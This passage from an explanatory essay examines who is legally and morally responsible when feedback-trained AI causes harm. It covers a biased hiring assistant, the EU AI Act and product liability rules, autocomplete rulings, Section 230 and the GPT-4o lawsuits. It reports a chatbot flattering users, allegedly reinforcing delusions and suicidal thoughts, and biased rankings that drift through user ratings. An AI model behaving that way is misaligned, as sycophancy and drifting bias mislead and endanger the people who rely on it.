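A developer might also try to escape responsibility by giving control away, either by letting each employer retrain a separate copy of the assistant or by writing into the contract that customers are responsible for the results. An employer that retrains its own copy has taken over part of the developer's role and should take on the duty to test what it trained. The original developer remains responsible for the default settings and for whether it gave customers the means to test. A contract alone doesn't change who can see or fix the bias. Cooper and colleagues warn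 against using "the human user as scapegoat", and cite Tesla accidents in which blaming drivers for misuse drew attention away from unclear or misleading design.

The developer and the deployer may also blame each other, but each has its own duties, and one party's failure doesn't excuse the other's. The developer failed to test the rankings, and the employer failed to look beyond the top of the list. Ruth also needs someone to approach, and she doesn't even know the developer's name. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the party to blame from the party that has to explain itself, which may be whoever is best able to do so. The employer could have to answer Ruth's questions first, and then demand answers from the developer.

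This seems the best of the five proposals for deciding who is responsible for what has already happened to Ruth. It also explains the two Dutch rulings, since in each case the court looked at who could easily have fixed the problem. Young and Mühlhoff mostly address a different question, who should change how such systems work, so one can accept much of what they say about recruiters and still hold the developer mainly responsible for Ruth's loss. When the same company builds and runs a chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it has the duties of both developer and deployer.

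| Proposal | Recruiters (users) | Developer | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal shares | £5 each to Ruth | £10,000 to Ruth | £10,000 to Ruth |
| Faultless responsibility | Full responsibility by default, reduced if they could not easily have prevented the harm | Full responsibility, and the correction of the assistant | Full responsibility by default, and a change in how it uses the ranking |
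| Social connection | Joint action, for example through a professional association | The largest part in reform, because it has the most power | Pressure on the developer, because it benefits and can buy elsewhere |
| Collective responsibility | Awareness of their joint effect and political action with others | Compliance with the regulation that users and voters demand | The same |
| Role and control | Honest ratings and reports of suspicious rankings | Testing, correction and most of the compensation | Checks on rejected applicants, an explanation to Ruth, and compensation for its own failures |

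### Whom do people blame?

Psychologists and computer scientists have asked the public about cases much like Ruth's. In the first of three studies by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, 209 Americans read about a firm whose AI system had rejected a job applicant called Taylor. The system gave no reason, or said that she lacked experience, or said that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the firm deserved. (The researchers call the firm the "user", but it is a deployer in the sense used here.)

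The sexist reason increased blame most for the developer. The type of reason accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the firm, and had no clear effect on blame for the AI system. Participants also thought the developer and the firm had a much greater duty than the AI system to make sure the decision was right. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the developer's duty at 4.1, the firm's at 4.0 and the AI system's at 2.7.

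Two further studies, with 406 and 538 participants, used a hospital scenario in which an AI system classified a patient as non-critical. Blame for the developer depended most on whether the system's reason was discriminatory, while blame for the hospital depended most on whether the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may blame each party for what it controls, because a developer decides how a system reasons and a deployer decides where its mistakes can do damage. If so, lay opinion is close to the view based on role and control, but the researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

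Many participants were also willing to blame the machine. Those who stressed its part in the decision blamed it about as much as they blamed the developer and the deployer, while those who rejected the idea of blaming software barely blamed it. In the earlier experiments by Lima and colleagues, with about 200 people in each, participants evaluated AI systems and human judges that had either advised on or made bail decisions about real defendants in Florida. They blamed the two about equally, though they assigned less blame than most other kinds of responsibility. They thought the human judges had more authority over the task and more of an obligation to protect defendants' rights or prevent further crimes.

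These findings don't settle who is responsible. In the hospital stories, the AI system's classification and the developer's conduct were the same whether the patient lived or died, yet participants blamed the developer more when she died. That may be a reasonable response to a tragedy, but it is a poor guide to how carefully anyone behaved. The answers also depend on which parties participants are asked about. The bail experiments didn't ask about developers, so participants who thought the programmers were at fault couldn't say so. The samples weren't representative either. In one bail experiment, 59% of participants were liberals, compared with about a third of the American public.

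Even if a perfect sample agreed on whom to blame, that would not settle who should be responsible. Most people might blame a machine that understands nothing and cannot compensate anyone. That could suit a company, although in the 2023 studies blaming the machine did not reduce the blame placed on developers. Findings like these are more useful for predicting whether the public will accept a rule. Lima and colleagues warn that a liability rule that ignores public opinion may seem alien to the people it governs. They found that people blamed several parties, and they suggest considering rules that hold more than one of them liable. Their studies do not show how people would judge the recruiters in Ruth's case, because no participant rated the blame of anyone whose feedback had trained the system.

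## Who answers in law?

If responsibility depends on role and control, the developer of the hiring assistant is responsible for most of Ruth's loss. Lawmakers have often reasoned the same way, but a court also needs a rule that covers her kind of harm. If Ruth had applied in an EU country, the law there would set duties for this kind of system, but the EU's new rules on compensation for defective software would not cover her.

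### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, explicitly addresses feedback loops in Article 15(4), set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The rule covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible", and must take measures against any loops that remain. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* illustrates the rule with a hiring assistant that is retrained on its own biased output.

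A developer might argue that its assistant doesn't "continue to learn", because each version stays fixed until the next monthly retraining. Article 15(4) doesn't settle this. But Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. That duty applies whether or not the released version keeps learning.

Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring: the developer must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Recital 155 explains that this monitoring is key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that keep learning. If the developer of a hiring assistant never compared the assistant's rankings by age, it would find it hard to show that it had monitored the system properly.

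These duties cover only high-risk systems. Some are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Others have uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Ordinary chatbots, most recommenders and search suggestions are not on the list. A chatbot's developer must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Article 15(4) doesn't apply to either group, so it would not have covered OpenAI's flattering update. But an employer that adapts an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants can become subject to the duties of a high-risk system's developer.

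The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that Europe's standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that developers need. By October they had published only one, on quality management. Developers therefore have no agreed way to measure whether they have reduced feedback loops "as far as possible", as the Act will require. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment only delayed the rules.

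When the rules apply, authorities can fine a developer, and Ruth can ask the employer to explain the assistant's role in her rejection. But she would have to claim her lost earnings under a different law.

### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even without proof of fault. It counts software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers.

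EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until Austria passes a law, an Austrian can't simply rely on the directive against a company, because directives generally bind private parties only through national law.

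Older products stay under the previous rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, and the directive then treats the result as a new product. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a change counts only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. If a bias builds up over 30 small updates, each update might fall below that threshold.

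Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts deciding this must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This almost directly answers Matthias, who thought it unfair to hold makers responsible for machines whose behaviour they couldn't predict. Warnings are not enough to make a defective product safe, so a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't protect its developer.

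Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. This defence isn't available when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. A developer has control as long as it can supply updates, and during that time it can't use the defence for a bias that users' ratings created after release. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless national law excludes that defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. Since Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, a developer could hardly use this second defence for sycophancy today.

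The person claiming compensation must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several rules make this easier:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
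- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

The developer can rebut each presumption. The claimant has to connect her injury to the defect, but she does not have to prove that user feedback caused the drift or whose feedback it was. The defect's origin matters mainly to the developer. The developer also cannot reduce what it owes by showing that other people's conduct contributed to the damage.

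### Would a biased output be enough?

The European Union's product liability directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that aren't used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves, so a biased output alone would not be enough for liability under the directive.

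| Harm | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ruth loses £30,000 in earnings after a biased ranking | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Tom loses his savings after a chatbot praises his business plan | No, for the same reason |
| A user stops taking medication with a chatbot's encouragement and is injured | Yes, if the chatbot was defective and the defect caused the injury |
| A user develops a medically recognised mental illness | Yes, on the same conditions, including earnings lost through the illness |

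If the rejection had made Ruth clinically depressed, she could in principle claim for the depression and the income it cost her, but still not for the job. Her better option is EU equality law, which prohibits age discrimination in hiring. That claim is mainly against the employer, which didn't train the assistant. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to sue AI developers for fault, including over some harms that the product rules don't cover.

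The line between software and information is also uncertain. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that printing dangerous health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a product, but its developer could argue that the advice was only information. The reply is that the chatbot's software composes a new answer for each user, which a newspaper doesn't do. Courts haven't yet settled how far that reply applies.

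### When users' searches become suggestions

Google's autocomplete, which suggests searches as a person types, raised a similar question long before chatbots did. Its suggestions depend partly on earlier users' searches, and clicking a suggestion may make it more common, which can create a feedback loop. Google argued that it had no control over the combinations of words, as the digital rights group EDRi reports in *Germany*.

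In May 2010, a German businessman whom the courts call R.S. found that typing his name produced the suggestions "Scientology" and "fraud". He and his company, which sold cosmetics and food supplements, sued, saying he had no connection with either, and lost in the Cologne courts. The appeal court thought the suggestions meant only that earlier users had searched for these words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages, and that this was true.

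In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned that judgment. It reasoned that people expect a search engine's suggestions to relate to the name they typed, so the suggestions implied a factual connection between R.S. and fraud. Google was directly responsible for that connection because its program had analysed users' behaviour and produced the suggestions. This made them Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the legal protection for companies that merely store or transmit other people's material.

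But the court limited Google's liability. It reasoned that developing the software was a legitimate business, that harmful combinations arose only through users' actions, and that checking every suggestion in advance would be unreasonable. Google generally had to act only once it knew of a violation, and then had to prevent it from recurring. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, when the case returned to Cologne, the Cologne court found that Google had met this duty for the suggestion "fraud" by removing it quickly.

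France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled differently five weeks after the German ruling. The insurer Lyonnaise de Garantie had sued Google for suggesting the word "escroc" (crook) after its name. The court ruled for Google, reasoning that the suggestions came from an automatic process with unpredictable results, so Google had not intended to express anything by them. The French and German courts differed on whether the output of a program that reflects its users counts as the company's own speech.

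The German view seems the better one for a chatbot that learns from ratings. Users who searched for R.S. at least typed the offending words, whereas someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up has written none of the flattery the next user receives. The court's remedy is less suitable. Google could delete one suggestion when one person complained, but a developer can't delete a general tendency to flatter, and somebody who enjoys the flattery won't complain. A duty to act on notice works when a visible sentence harms an identifiable person, but the developer has to look for a bias that builds slowly.

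### Is a chatbot's answer someone else's speech?

The American version of this dispute concerns Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on a social network, the person it harms can generally sue the user but not the network. The protection doesn't cover information that the company is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

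A developer could argue that its chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. Courts have protected some automated processing of that kind. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google after an automatic search excerpt ran two court cases together and seemed to connect a man with child abuse. But nobody else wrote the sentence that a chatbot produces. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it shouldn't cover such text.

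User feedback doesn't make the argument for protection much stronger. A thumbs-up is information from a user, but Tom lost his money because of an answer the developer's model generated. The developer also chose to turn approval into a training reward, which looks more like developing the content than hosting it.

Courts disagree even about whether Section 230 protects recommendations of videos and posts that other people made. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore not protected. Another, in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), held that arranging users' posts with an algorithm was part of publishing them and therefore protected. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused TikTok protection against claims that its features are addictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction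 Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). None of these cases was about AI-written text, but they matter because a plaintiff can often avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's design rather than a particular message.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Families suing OpenAI have taken that approach. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In November, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleged that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods's *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

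In February 2026, a California court brought twelve such cases together into a coordinated proceeding. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion in which eight of these cases appear. Five of the eight are about deaths, including the deaths of two minors.

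A related dispute involves harm to someone other than the chatbot's user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

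On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, mainly over allegedly false claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also present sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. Four more private suits followed the same day, and the lawyers expected them to join the coordinated cases. In October these were all still allegations, and no court had ruled on whether a sycophantic chatbot is a defective product.

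California's law on defective design would help the plaintiffs if it applies. Once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. As in the EU, nobody has to identify the users whose approval encouraged the flattery. But OpenAI may dispute whether ChatGPT is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against another chatbot company go forward, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas it expressed. Sycophancy is hard to classify as one or the other because it is built into the software but appears only in what the chatbot says.

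Causation and foreseeability are also disputed. In a separate case over a mass shooting in Florida, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument could be harder to make about flattery, because OpenAI staff had raised concerns before the April 2025 release. But evidence that a model flattered people in general doesn't prove that flattery caused a particular death.

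### Customers' ratings and discrimination at work

Companies used customers' judgements to make decisions about workers well before they trained chatbots on users' judgements. In *Discriminating Tastes* (2017), Rosenblat, Levy and colleagues studied Uber, where passengers rate drivers from one to five stars. Uber could remove a driver whose average fell below about 4.6. American law forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, but it doesn't forbid a passenger to give a driver one star out of prejudice. Rosenblat and colleagues argued that customers' bias could therefore affect Uber's decisions about drivers, even though Uber couldn't lawfully discriminate itself.

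Suppose a driver would average 4.65 stars if everyone rated fairly. If only one passenger in 70 gives one star out of prejudice instead, the average drops just below 4.6. No single rating proves prejudice, and Uber never has to consider the driver's race.

Courts have long refused to accept customers' prejudice as an excuse for discrimination. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), an airline had hired only women as cabin attendants, partly because passengers preferred them. A federal appeals court held that this preference didn't justify excluding men. A rating system can have the same effect without an open policy like Pan American's. The law also prohibits some neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, unless the employer can justify them. To use that rule, an Uber driver needs figures on ratings by race, which Uber might not collect and drivers can't see.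 The driver may also have to prove that he is an employee, since federal employment discrimination law generally doesn't protect independent contractors. Thomas Liu, an Asian American driver, sued Uber in 2020 over this kind of disproportionate harm, and much of the dispute was about whether he had enough statistical evidence to proceed.

A case closer to Ruth's involves Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. Derek Mobley claims that Workday discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied to many employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. These preliminary rulings didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, but after them a claimant like Ruth might be able to sue a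 developer that rejected applicants on employers' behalf, as well as the employer.

### Dividing the bill among several defendants

Courts have three main ways to divide liability when several parties contribute to one harm. Each becomes impractical when the defendants are users who rated a system. For example, none would be a practical way to divide liability for Ruth's £30,000 if there were a million anonymous raters instead of the 2,000 recruiters.

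Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the full amount from any liable party, which can then ask the others for their shares. The European Union's directive uses this rule, so if a defective language model makes a chatbot defective, the injured person can claim everything from the maker of either one. The companies then have to settle among themselves how many parties share the liability, a number that changed everyone's share in Ruth's case when a fourth company appeared. Applied to raters, the same rule would let Ruth claim £30,000 from one person for one click, and that person would have to seek 3p from each of the other 999,999.

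Proportionate liability makes each party pay only its own share. If the developer, the employer and the raters as a group were each responsible for a third, the two companies would owe Ruth £10,000 each. Each rater would owe a penny, which would cost more than that to collect, so Ruth would in practice lose a third of her compensation. This rule protects defendants from paying for others, but the victim bears the share of anyone she can't find or who can't pay.

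Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for the tumours she developed as an adult. About 200 companies had made DES using the same formula, and she couldn't find out which had made her mother's pills. The court held that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay damages in proportion to its share unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills.

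The rule is fairer over many cases than in any single one. Suppose DES injured 1,000 women and one company sold 10% of it. That company's pills probably injured about 100 of the women. If the company pays 10% of each woman's damages, it pays about as much in total as if it had fully compensated those 100.

Market-share liability doesn't fit ratings well. One company had made the pills that Sindell's mother took, but the evidence of which one was missing. Ratings affect a system jointly, so usually no single rater is responsible, even when the records are perfect. Ratings also aren't interchangeable like pills, since filtering, sampling and timing give some far more influence than others. Drug companies had sales records, profits and often insurance, and they could have tested DES. A rater has none of these advantages and may have done nothing wrong. Market-share liability might someday help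 a person harmed by one of several nearly identical AI products, but courts have mostly limited it to products as uniform as DES.

| Rule | Applied to two companies | Applied to a million raters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Either pays £30,000, then recovers part of it from the other | One rater owes £30,000 and must pursue the rest for 3p each |
| Proportionate | £10,000 each, if each is responsible for a third | 1p each for the remaining third |
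| Market share | Sales can show each company's share, if the products are alike | No sales, and no reliable measure of influence |

Joint liability does suit users who deliberately work together. Courts have long held that people who carry out a common plan to cause harm are each liable for all of the harm, so members of a forum who agreed to corrupt a chatbot couldn't each pay for only a small share. A victim would still have to identify them and prove the plan. Under the EU's rules, even a successful claim against them wouldn't reduce the developer's liability to a person injured by its defective chatbot.
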